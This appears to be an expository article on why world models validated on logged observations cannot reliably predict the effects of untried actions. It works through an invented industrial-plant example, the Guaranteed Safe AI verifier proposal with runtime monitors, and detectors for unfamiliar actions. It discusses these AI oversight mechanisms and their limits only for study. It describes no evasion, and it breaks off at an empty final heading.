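# Predicting the effects of novel actions with world models validated on observations

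## The question put to a world model before an agent acts

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a model that predicts what follows when an agent takes a given action in a given situation. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do for the flight of an aircraft, or train one on data. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) note that researchers now use the term for simulators, predictors of the next observation, and even the knowledge implicit in a large generative model. One main use is planning, in which a program runs candidate actions through the model, compares the predicted results and picks an action before acting in the world.

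To plan, an agent needs a world model to predict what would happen if it took an action. That action may be one that nobody in the records took, or a familiar one taken for different reasons. People often trust a world model because its predictions match recorded data, but causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, shows that this match alone is not enough to predict the effects of such actions. It also shows, in part, what else is needed.

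### A safety guarantee that rests on a world model

The problem matters most when safety would depend on the model's answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving an AI system a safety specification, which states mathematically what effects on the world are acceptable, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A verifier then checks whether the AI satisfies the specification according to the model, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can audit. No output reaches the world without the verifier's approval. The verifier needs a world model because most of what we want from an AI concerns outcomes. Without one, it can check that a program never prints a certain string, but not that nobody gets hurt.

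In the paper's formal definition, the world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The definition allows a set because the modeller may not know enough to choose a single distribution. In the paper's example, the model can include a whole class of ways in which a person might act, and the verifier must then check the specification against every one of them. The model need not describe the whole world, but it must cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, overestimating them where feasible. It must also answer queries about what would happen as a result of a given output from the AI.

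A calculation in one of the paper's footnotes shows how strong that last demand is. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of a thousand steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this bound is about 0.37, so ε needs to be small. It also needs to be the error rate for the steps that the AI's own plan would take. An error rate measured on what other people did in the past is a different number and may be much lower.

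Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and accuracy on recorded data does not by itself qualify a model for any level. A trained black-box simulator is Level 1. At Level 2, machine learning produces a distribution over causal models, which is tested by checking whether it assigns enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law.

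Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone must now show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered bugs in the program and not the physical landing. Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods, and argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating an entire human body. One reader objected that the proposal involves narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. The proposal does list the synthesiser among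 its easy early applications, but its worked example on DNA screening calls for a broad world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author, concedes that no model represents the world perfectly but says that soundness is enough. For example, a model may claim only that a temperature will stay below 50, without giving the exact value, and a proof can build on that claim if it is true. A runtime monitor adds further protection by comparing predictions with incoming observations and handing control to a more cautious backup system when they diverge. A sceptical commenter beneath the reply calls it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee.

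The remark about monitoring seems too quick, since a monitor still has plenty to do when a guarantee is relative to a model. But a monitor can detect a wrong prediction only after the observations come in, which is little help if the first unpredicted event is an explosion. The appeal to soundness also has a gap, because the temperature bound has to hold when the AI acts, and a bound that held throughout the records was tested only under the actions people were taking then, for whatever reasons they had.

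Dalrymple later led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA intended to put these ideas into practice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme reaffirmed its vision but dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems, and extended its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Nora Ammann, the present director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on such a "gatekeeper" had become less likely, and put cybersecurity first among the applications. For scientific models of climate, epidemics and the like, where the causal structure is uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. This is a sensible retreat, but it doesn't settle whether a model correctly predicts the effects of an action, because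 a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong about them.

### What validation on held-out logs measures

Logs are records of situations, actions and outcomes, collected without control over who took which action. A doctor, an older controller or a night shift might have chosen the actions. The behaviour policy is the rule behind those choices, whether or not anyone could write it down.

Ordinary validation works as follows. The engineers set part of the logs aside, fit the world model to the rest, and have the model predict the outcome of each set-aside record from its situation and action. Then they score the predictions. A common score charges the model −log q(y | x, a) for a record with situation x, action a and outcome y, where q(y | x, a) is the probability the model gave to the outcome that in fact occurred. With a great many records, the average charge approaches

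Σₓ P(x) Σₐ β(a | x) Σᵧ P(y | x, a) · [−log q(y | x, a)],

where P(x) is how often situation x comes up and β(a | x) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in it. The model gets the lowest possible charge by matching P(y | x, a), the frequency with which y followed among the records with that situation and that action.

A model that has memorised its training records will do badly on this test. A model that does well has captured the pattern in the logs and will keep predicting well as long as the same people keep acting in the same way. But the formula weights the error on each action by β(a | x). An action that the behaviour policy takes once in a thousand times contributes about a thousandth of the records behind the average, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still score well. An action that never occurs has weight zero, so the model's predictions for it don't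 affect the score. Even where the weight is large, the test measures how well the model predicts what happened when people *chose* the action, which may depend partly on their reasons for choosing it.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that empirical testing in general assumes test inputs sufficiently similar to those met in deployment. When a world model serves an agent, the agent's action is one of those inputs. Putting a new agent in charge replaces β with the agent's own rule, so the assumption is in doubt from the first day, even if nothing else in the world has changed.

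### The causal vocabulary

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a mechanism for each variable, and a probability distribution over the influences that the model leaves out. A mechanism is the rule that determines a variable Xᵢ from its direct causes and the left-out influences Uᵢ, written Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ). For example, a model might include air pressure, the reading on a barometer, and storms. The mechanism for the reading takes the pressure and adds some error from a sticky needle. The mechanism for storms takes the pressure, along with much else about the atmosphere, and determines whether there is a storm. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, so this one has arrows from pressure to reading and from pressure to storm, but none between reading and storm.

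The observational distribution, P(y | a), describes how outcomes are distributed among the cases where a occurred. For example, storms are common on days when a barometer reads low. An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to a from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, as when someone pushes the barometer's needle down. In the model, this means replacing the mechanism for the reading with the constant "low" and leaving every other mechanism alone. The interventional distribution, P(y | do(a)), is the resulting distribution of outcomes. Here it is the overall frequency of storms, because pushing the needle doesn't affect the weather. A forecaster could therefore use barometer logs to predict storms from low readings, but couldn't prevent storms by holding the needle up.

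If the logs contain barometer readings and storms but not air pressure, pressure is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the variable we propose to set and the outcome. For an agent, that variable is its action.

Support, also known as positivity, is the condition that the action had a positive probability in the logs in the situation in question. It applies to the action and situation together. For example, a bridge's records may include many heavy lorries and many icy nights, but no heavy lorry on an icy night. However long they are, those records lack support for sending a heavy lorry across in the ice.

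A quantity is identifiable if the available distributions, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. If we know only that two crates weigh 10 kilograms together, the weight of the first is not identifiable, and weighing the pair again on better scales will not help. If we also assume that the crates weigh the same, the first must weigh 5 kilograms. Making an unidentifiable quantity identifiable therefore requires a different kind of data or another assumption, rather than more of the same data.

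Kori and Russo first define an entire world model as identifiable when any two candidates that yield the same observable distribution must be the same model. They consider this rarely the right target, since two models may differ only in how they label the objects in a scene. To vet an action, we only need all the models that fit the logs and satisfy the assumptions to give the same value for P(y | x, do(a)).

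They also state when a world model's ordinary prediction, conditional on an action, can also serve as a prediction about an intervention. The conditions are support, no unmeasured confounding of action and outcome given the state (which randomising the actions would ensure), and consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of an action is the one that would have followed had somebody imposed that action. Where these conditions fail, the prediction "is only a predictive conditional". A world model is interventionally correct when its predicted outcome distribution equals the true one for every sequence of actions it may be queried on. A verifier would like this property, which is much more demanding than a good score on held-out logs.

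### A plant with a hidden fault

A small invented example lets readers check such claims with arithmetic. An industrial plant has a fault with probability 0.2. No instrument records the fault, but the operators can hear it, and they vent the vessel far more often when they do. Venting reduces the risk of a rupture if there is a fault and makes no difference otherwise.

| State of the plant | Probability | Operators vent | Rupture if vented | Rupture if not vented |
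|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No fault | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The logs record only whether the operators vented and whether the vessel ruptured. A third action is to dump the contents, which nobody has done.

The fault affects both the action and rupture, and the action also affects rupture. The fault is therefore a confounder, and it is hidden because the logs don't record it. The "Operators vent" column is the behaviour policy, and whoever trains a world model on the logs sees neither that column nor the split between faulty and sound plants. Suppose the owners want to replace the operators with an AI agent that cannot hear the fault. A safety specification caps the probability of rupture, and before the agent acts, a verifier needs three probabilities from the world model: P(rupture | do(vent)), P(rupture | do(not vent)) and P(rupture | do(dump)).

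### Ways for an action to be new

"Novel action" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

The action may be familiar and only the rule for choosing it new. The plant's logs contain many examples of venting, so there is enough data on the action itself. But the operators vented mostly because they heard signs of a fault, whereas an agent might vent every hour or whenever a gauge passes some mark. This intervention removes the causal arrow from fault to venting. Whether the logged frequency of rupture after venting still applies depends on how much of it was due to the faults that prompted the operators to vent. Two models that fit the logs equally well can therefore predict different rupture rates under the agent's rule.

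Dumping the contents is new in a more obvious way, since nobody has done it in this situation. The logs therefore contain no examples of it, and a learned model's prediction comes from assumptions its designers built in or from incidental effects of its training. Other plants have dumped their contents many times, and their results can sometimes carry over (this is called transportability), but only with some account of how those plants differ from this one.

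An action may also change a mechanism that stayed fixed throughout the logs, or involve something for which the model has no variable. The agent might fit a stiffer seal to the vessel, which would invalidate the whole table of rupture probabilities. Or it might add a chemical that reacts with the contents, which the model can't represent because its variables cover only venting and rupture. These actions change more than a textbook intervention does, which replaces only the mechanism that determines the action.

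Such changes need not be deliberate. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without trouble, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The car does only what it did in the tests, but its presence has changed how other drivers behave, and the test data don't include their new behavior.

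## Models that fit the same logs and disagree about actions

Suppose the plant's owners have 10,000 records. Vessels ruptured in 376 of the 2,600 records where operators vented (14.5%) and in 264 of the 7,400 where they didn't (3.6%), so the logs make venting look dangerous.

In fact it is protective. The operators vented in 1,800 of the 2,000 cases with a fault and in only 800 of the 8,000 cases without one. So 69% of the vented vessels were faulty, against less than 3% of the unvented ones, and the logs compare mostly faulty vessels with almost entirely sound ones. Imposing an action breaks the link between fault and venting, and each action then meets faults at their ordinary rate of 20%:

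P(rupture | do(vent)) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.056

P(rupture | do(not vent)) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136

The ranking reverses. Ruptures would occur in 5.6% of cases if an agent always vented and in 13.6% if it never vented.

The error can also make a harmful action look helpful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented medical case in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors prescribe it mostly for a symptom that only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop, and the drug helps those patients while harming the rest. About 44% survive under the doctors' own choices, so they are prescribing well, but their records are not evidence for treating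 everyone.

### Three models and one set of logs

The simplest model that fits the plant's logs does not include a fault. In it, the operators vent at random 26% of the time, and venting raises the risk of rupture from 3.6% to 14.5%, perhaps by shaking the vessel. This model reproduces the frequency of every combination in the logs exactly, and under it the best policy is never to vent. Owners who adopted that policy would expect ruptures in 3.6% of cases but get them in 13.6%, more than twice the 6.4% they had under the operators. If the safety specification capped the risk at 10%, a verifier using this model would wrongly approve leaving the vessel alone and wrongly forbid venting.

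Another model that fits the logs has a hidden condition of the plant that determines both whether the operators vent and whether the vessel ruptures, while venting has no effect on ruptures. Under this model, the rupture rate is 6.4% whatever the agent does.

| Model | Logs: rupture after venting | Logs: rupture after no venting | Rupture if venting is imposed | Rupture if not venting is imposed |
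|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault, venting helps (the truth) | 14.5% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| No hidden fault, venting harms | 14.5% | 3.6% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Hidden condition settles both, venting does nothing | 14.5% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Held-out logs cannot separate these models, because all three give the same predictions for the records. Each has an average log loss of about 0.22, using natural logarithms. Validation can even penalise a model for predicting the effects of imposed actions correctly. Many learned world models give a single prediction for each action, whether somebody chose the action or imposed it. If such a model gave the correct figures for imposed actions, 5.6% and 13.6%, its average loss on the logs would be about 0.28, higher than that of the model that recommends never venting.

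Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, describe the same problem for a digital twin, a simulation built to predict how a particular real system responds to interventions. In their toy example, the system is a make of car that stops under hard braking if its brake pads are new but skids if they are old. Drivers know the age of their pads and avoid braking hard when the pads are old, but the data do not include pad age. A twin that models only cars with new pads will therefore match the data better than one that models the whole fleet.

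Preferring simpler models doesn't help the plant's owners either, because the model without a fault has fewer variables and fewer parameters to estimate than the true model.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The plant's problem can arise in other systems too. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a structural causal model into three layers. Layer 1 covers observational distributions, and Layer 2 adds interventional ones. Layer 3 adds questions about what would have happened to the same case under a different action, such as whether a vessel that ruptured would have survived if the operators had vented it.

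They then define when logs alone would suffice. Layer 2 *collapses* to Layer 1 if every structural causal model that has the same recorded variables as the true model, and agrees with it on all of Layer 1, also agrees with it on all of Layer 2. In that case, anyone could fit a model to enough logs and use it to predict the effects of actions, even if it wasn't the true model.

According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the set of models for which any layer collapses to a lower one has measure zero. Two models count as the same here if they agree on every Layer 3 probability. The theorem assumes finitely many recorded variables with finitely many values each, so a list of K probabilities describes each model, where K is fixed, and the models fill a region of K-dimensional space. The exceptional models take up no volume in that region, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A model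 drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being an exception. The only other assumption is that the mechanisms can be put in an order, with no variable helping to cause itself.

Layer 2 (interventions) provably never collapses to Layer 1 (logs), for any model, so the real world cannot be an exception. The theorem needs the qualifier "almost all" only for the step from Layer 2 to Layer 3. There is still reason for caution, because the theorem guarantees only that some question about interventions is undetermined, not that every such question is. It also puts no restrictions on the rival models, so somebody who knows enough about the plant to exclude some of them may still be able to compute the effect of venting.

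The proof for Layers 1 and 2 constructs a rival to any given true model. If some recorded variable affects another in the true model, the rival has a single hidden variable that determines all the recorded ones. This rival can reproduce any observational distribution, but intervening on one of its recorded variables never changes another. The third model in the table is an example.

If no recorded variable affects any other, the builder of a rival model has to add an effect that the logs will not reveal. In the paper's example, half the patients get a treatment that does nothing, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. In the rival model, a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, but doctors never treat them. Both models produce the same records, but in the rival, treating everyone would raise recovery from one half to three quarters.

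For Layers 2 and 3, the proof alters the model slightly so that every interventional probability stays the same but some joint probability across different actions changes. This works whenever the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship, as they do in almost all models.

Two models can fit the same data and disagree about actions even without a hidden confounder. In another example from the same paper, a signal passes along a chain of three variables, and the two models produce the same data but differ in the signal's direction. If each link flips the signal 10% of the time, setting the variable at one end to 1 makes the variable at the other end 1 with probability 0.82 in one model and 0.5 in the other. An agent's logs usually include times, which rule out the outcome having caused the action but don't rule out a common cause of both, so hidden confounding is the harder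 problem here.

### Plans of several steps, more data and larger networks

An agent usually wants to evaluate a plan, which here means a fixed sequence of actions, and Cornish and colleagues give the corresponding result for this case. If there is a positive probability that the recorded actions differ from the plan in at least one step, then without further assumptions the logs do not identify how the process would unfold under the plan. This condition is very weak, because it fails only if everyone in the logs always carried out exactly that plan.

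We again prove this by constructing a rival world. We pick a step by which some of the operators had departed from the plan. The logs don't show what would have happened in those cases had the operators kept to it. We therefore keep the true outcomes wherever the operators followed the plan, and assign every other case the same outcome at that step, chosen so that it does not match the truth. The rival world produces the same records but a different distribution of outcomes under the plan. For the one-step plan of venting, we could stipulate that each of the 7,400 unvented vessels would have ruptured if vented, which puts the risk of venting at 78%. An engineer would reject this assumption, but would do so using knowledge that did not come from the logs.

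Logs constrain a model's predictions less for long plans, because operators are less likely to have matched a long plan at every step. If they match each step independently with probability 0.9, they match all of a twenty-step plan only about 12% of the time.

Cornish and colleagues conclude that logs alone cannot certify a digital twin as interventionally correct. A certifying test would have to establish a condition that implies correctness, and that condition would determine the interventional distribution, which the logs leave undetermined. They present this as a standard fact of causal inference that seems less familiar to people who build digital twins. They therefore look for proof that a twin is wrong, which logs can sometimes provide.

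More data does not help, because the theorem already assumes infinite data. With 10,000 records, the margin of error on the 14.5% figure is about 1.4 percentage points. A hundred times as many records would cut the margin to about 0.14 points but would not bring the figure any closer to 5.6%.

Larger networks fail for a related reason. Training minimizes loss on the logs, and all three models in the table reach the same minimum. A larger network's estimate may be closer to 14.5%, but if the network contains something like the true mechanism, that comes from its architecture or its other training data. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time doesn't help either.

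### Predicting a future and working back to an action

Some robotics researchers now build world-action models, which first predict a future, such as the next stretch of video, and then infer an action that goes with it. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that under ideal training this method amounts to imitation, although it looks a lot like planning because the system appears to imagine a result and work out how to get there.

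The system learns two things from demonstrations: how often a future y follows a history h, and how often the demonstrator had taken action a when h led to y. Sampling a future and then an action gives

Σᵧ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h),

which is how often the demonstrator took action a after that history. A network that copies the demonstrator directly, without predicting any future, arrives at the same policy. The result assumes that both systems see the same histories and demonstrations, that they can represent the true probabilities, that training finds the optimum, and that the world-action model samples futures in the proportions it learned.

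Trained on the plant's logs, such a system would predict a rupture 6.4% of the time and then infer venting with probability 59%. Otherwise, it would predict no rupture and infer venting with probability 24%. Overall, it would vent in 26% of cases, as the operators did, but at random with respect to the fault, because it has no access to the sound of the fault. The rupture rate would be 11.5%, compared with 6.4% under the operators. Yu allows for this gap by noting that copying how often a demonstrator takes each action reproduces the demonstrator's results only if the history includes everything the demonstrator acted on.

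Making the system always aim for a future without a rupture raises the plant's rupture rate to 11.7%. In the logs, venting tends to accompany ruptures, so under this change venting drops to 24%. Yu's equivalence does not cover a system that picks its futures this way.

To choose well, the system would have to plan, which takes a separate prediction for each action it might impose. A predictor that is not told the candidate action cannot supply these. It has to average over the actions, and Yu shows that no amount of training removes the resulting error. The two parts of a world-action model can, however, be rearranged into a prediction for each action:

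p(y | h, a) = p(y | h) p(a | h, y) / p(a | h).

In the plant, this returns 14.5% and 3.6%. Reading such figures as effects requires support, consistency and that no unrecorded factor influences both action and outcome, as it does for any other predictor fitted to logs.

Yu uses two small environments to show why the last condition matters. In both, the demonstrator sees a coin toss that the records omit, and chooses action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. The outcome copies the action in the first environment and the coin in the second. The records from the two environments look the same, with action and outcome both 1 half the time and both 0 the other half. But imposing action 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first environment and only half the time in the second. Yu remarks that greater model capacity can't make up for missing interventions or unrecorded confounders. In another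 of Yu's examples, a single trial of an action that nobody in the logs took is enough to find the best policy, while any learner limited to the logs can fall short of the best by at least a quarter of the utility scale.

World-action models may still be useful. Yu accepts that predicting futures may help a system learn from video or from limited data, which the proofs don't address. But outperforming a direct imitator doesn't show that a robot can compare actions. To test this, Yu recommends checking the robot's predictions for several specified actions from the same state.

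### Logs that contain everything behind the choice

Some logs are free of hidden confounding. Cornish and colleagues explain that this requires each action to depend only on what the logs contain up to that point, plus randomness unconnected with the process, such as a coin toss. If the plant had recorded the fault, the rupture rates among faulty vessels would have shown the true effects, 20% with venting and 60% without. If the operators had tossed a coin to decide when to vent, the raw rupture rates would have been about 5.6% with venting and 13.6% without, even with the fault still unrecorded.

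The authors also prove that there is no confounding if the process is deterministic, meaning that the recorded history and the actions fully determine each outcome, leaving nothing for a hidden factor to influence. They suggest that this may be a reasonable assumption in some low-level physics or engineering settings, but think it rarely holds for random processes and typical datasets.

An AI agent's logs seem the best candidate for an exception. Its developers can save every input it receives, and its choice depends on those inputs and on random numbers, so it cannot respond to the fault if it cannot hear it. If the owners let it choose partly at random, its logs would give the right figures for both actions.

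This reply works for only some logs. The world model must be given everything the agent observed. If the agent had the full camera feed and the logs keep only a summary, anything the summary omits can be a hidden confounder. If a human supervisor approves or vetoes actions, the logged actions can again depend on what a person hears, as they did with the operators. Software updates can also introduce confounding. If the owners install a more cautious version each winter, when the seals are brittle, the choice of action varies with the season, so the logs must record the season. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation also leaves no records of the alternatives.

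Handovers cause a subtler problem, which Cornish and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Suppose the agent takes over and finds that somebody vented the vessel ten minutes ago. If an operator vented it, the probability of a fault is 69%. If the agent vented it blindly, the probability is still 20%. Unless the logs include who acted, the two histories look the same, and a model that predicts correctly for one will be wrong for the other.

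Video is further from meeting the requirement. It offers far more material than any agent's logs, but it rarely comes with a record of the actions, so a developer may train a second model to infer them from the footage. Like the operators, the people in the videos acted on things that weren't recorded. The inferred actions also depend on people's habits. Yu shows that even when the logged frequencies are true effects, the inferred probability of an action depends on both its effect and how often the demonstrator tends to take it.

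In an extreme version of the plant example, the footage shows only whether the vessel ruptured, and the labelling model always picks the likelier action. It would label every rupture "vented" (59% likely) and every other case "not vented" (76% likely). A world model trained on these labels would learn that venting always causes a rupture and that not venting never does. Footage that showed the valve would fix the labels, but it would still not include what the operators heard.

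### Training text that contains experiments

Another reply is that the training text of large language models includes clinical trial reports, engineering test results and bug reports in which somebody changed one thing and recorded what happened. A model trained on this text learns by passive prediction, but some of that text describes the results of interventions.

The theorem does leave this possibility open. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude from it that answering questions at one layer requires knowledge at that layer or higher, and an accurate report of an experiment is Layer 2 knowledge.

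A few test results can be enough to recover the correct rupture rates from the logs, even though neither source is enough alone. Suppose the vessel's manual reports that in tests, faulty vessels rupture 20% of the time if vented and 60% if not, and sound ones rupture 2% of the time either way. In the logs, 14.5% of the vented vessels ruptured, which implies that 69% of them were faulty. Of the unvented vessels, 3.6% ruptured, which implies that 2.7% were faulty. Weighting these fault rates by how often the operators vented gives an overall fault rate of 20%. The correct rupture rates are therefore 5.6% if every vessel is vented and 13.6% if none is.

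The calculation depends on the manual's figures holding for this vessel at its present age and with these contents. We also assume that the model performs the calculation, even though the same text contains many observational remarks, perhaps including operators' comments that vented vessels are the ones that blow up.

*Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) provides some evidence that passive training can teach more than associations. Its agents were trained only to imitate experts who experimented first and then used what they had found. The agents could then discover and use causal links that never appeared in their training data, as long as they could intervene at test time. A verifier can't rely on such interventions, because it has to predict an action's effects before the agent has tried anything.

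A good score on held-out text also wouldn't show whether a model had learned the effect of venting. The best prediction is 14.5% when the next sentence reports the plant's logs and 5.6% when it reports a trial on the same plant. A model can get both figures right and still give the wrong one when an agent asks what will happen if it vents.

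## Actions that never occur in the logs

A sensor that recorded the fault would let the plant's owners work out the effect of venting. It would not help them work out the effect of dumping the contents, because no operator has ever dumped them, so the logs contain no cases from which to calculate how often a rupture follows.

We can add a rule to the true model of the plant that a dumped vessel ruptures with probability r. The operators never dump a vessel, so the rule never affects the logs the model produces. Every value of r therefore fits the 10,000 records equally well, from 0, where dumping is safe, to 1, where it always ruptures the vessel.

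A trained world model still outputs a prediction for an action that never occurs in the logs. Suppose its designers code the action as how far a valve opens, with 0 for not venting, 1 for venting and 2 for dumping. A straight line through the logged rupture rates of 3.6% and 14.5% gives 25% for dumping, while a logistic curve through the same points, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, gives 44%. A third model, with a separate on/off input for each action, gets the same score on held-out logs as the other two, but its input for dumping is zero in every record. Ordinary training therefore never adjusts the weights attached to that input, and the prediction for dumping depends on their random starting values.

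Yu proves in a two-part theorem that missing support and hidden confounding are separate problems. In the proof for missing support, a demonstrator always takes action 0 and always gets outcome 0. The demonstrations are identical in two environments and nothing is hidden, yet the probability of outcome 1 under do(action 1) is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The proof for hidden confounding is the coin-toss example, in which the demonstrator takes each action half the time, so logs can be misleading even when they cover every action.

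To remove confounding, engineers record more of what the operators knew, but this divides the logs into more distinct situations and can leave more of them without any example of a given action. The plant's logs contain about 200 faulty vessels that nobody vented. If the engineers add ten yes-or-no readings to each record, there are 1,024 possible combinations of readings, and more than 800 of them will contain no unvented faulty vessel.

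### How planning makes the errors worse

An arbitrary prediction does little harm until somebody acts on it. A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Suppose the model correctly estimates the risk of rupture from venting at 5.6%, and 20 untried procedures would each rupture the vessel half the time. The model has no data on these procedures, so assume its estimates of their risks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one estimate is below 5.6% is 1 − 0.944²⁰, or about 68%. With 100 untried procedures, it is over 99%. When an estimate does fall below 5.6%, the planner chooses an untried procedure because its predicted risk is lower than that of venting, but its actual risk is about nine times as high. The harm comes from choosing the lowest estimate, since the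 estimates as a whole are unbiased and average the true risk of 50%.

As Yu remarks, this can happen even when the logged frequencies match the true effects of every action the demonstrator took. An optimised policy may choose other actions, or reach situations the demonstrator never reached, and its performance then depends on how the model extrapolates. Long plans make this more likely, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so an early error can lead the rest of the plan into states unlike those in the logs. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

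### Penalties and refusals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, usually by trial and error. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes learning by trial and error from using data that another policy generated. Learning only from such data is called offline reinforcement learning. From the start, its designers have had to deal with actions that never occur in the data.

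One approach is to refuse them, by letting the planner choose only among actions with enough records in similar situations. Another is to penalise them by scoring each action as

predicted value − λ · u(x, a),

where u(x, a) measures how uncertain the model is about action a in situation x, and λ sets how cautious the designers want to be. A penalty worth 50 percentage points of rupture risk would stop the planner from preferring any of the 20 untried procedures to venting.

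It would also stop the planner from dumping the contents if that were the safest action. Yu's work gives a way to measure this loss. In its example of an untried action that a single trial would settle, the familiar action earns 1/2, while the untried one earns 1 in a good environment and 0 in a bad one. A learner that takes the untried action with probability p falls short of the best by (1 − p)/2 in the good environment and by p/2 in the bad one. Taking it with probability 1/2 limits the shortfall to 1/4 in either environment. Always refusing it risks a shortfall of 1/2, as does always taking it.

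That measure gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size, which is a poor fit for a plant whose owners would gladly give up some output to avoid an explosion. Caution seems right for them most of the time. But refusing new actions requires a supported action that is safe enough to fall back on, and there may be none in an emergency, when every option is new.

### An experiment in spotting unfamiliar actions

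Both approaches need a way to identify actions that the model's training data doesn't cover. Counting records works for a valve with three positions, but a robot's cameras never record exactly the same scene twice. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built and tested a detector for robots in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

The world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Several additional networks are trained on the same data to make the same prediction. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and different where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as an uncertainty score. The score excludes the networks' estimates of randomness in the world itself, because familiar events can also be hard to predict.

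The method then computes the score on familiar recordings that were set aside, and sets a threshold that most of them stay below. A score above the threshold counts as a failure, as a toppled tower does. The system uses the world model to calculate which states still leave a way to avoid both kinds of failure. If the operator's next action would lead outside those states, the system substitutes its own action.

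The first test used a simulated car and 1,000 recorded drives, none of which entered the danger zone. The system correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. These results depended heavily on calibration. With the threshold loosened by 0.3, the system recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

A detector that judged only the predicted state, ignoring the action that led to it, recognised just 56%. The paper's explanation is that a world model often predicts something familiar when given something unfamiliar. In one demonstration, the imagined car drove into a danger zone that the training data never covered, and in the next frame it was suddenly somewhere safe, so that frame looked normal on its own.

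In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model was trained on 3,000 recorded attempts, and each filter was run from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
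| Conservative training, no detector (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative training, no detector (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar actions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a score that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating unfamiliar actions as failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. The paper's text says its preferred version had the lowest failure rate, but the variant that includes randomness had a slightly lower one, with many more unfinished runs. Even with the best filters, the robot failed in nearly one run in five. CQL and COMBO, offline reinforcement learning methods that train an agent to be pessimistic about actions outside the data, did poorly here. However, the paper adapted them to a safety problem that they weren't designed for, so this is weak evidence against penalties in general.

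The threshold's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms. If a new recording comes from the same source as the training data, then with a probability that the designers choose, most of its steps will fall below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar actions go undetected. Calibrating the threshold for those would have required a representative sample of unfamiliar actions, which wasn't available.

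### Unfamiliar actions and unknown effects

Such a detector can provide evidence that an action is unlike the training data, but it cannot determine the action's effect. An alarm about dumping would be correct whether dumping was the safest option or the most dangerous one.

The lack of an alarm is even less informative. The plant's logs contain 2,600 records of venting, so networks trained on them will all predict a chance of rupture close to 14.5%, which is the wrong figure for an agent that imposes venting. Their predictions can also match for an action that nobody took. If they all fit a straight line through the valve positions, they will all predict 25% for dumping, and their disagreement will be close to zero. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for transitions that their method classifies as familiar, and that the additional networks may not capture the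 world model's true uncertainty.

### Different ways of setting the same variable

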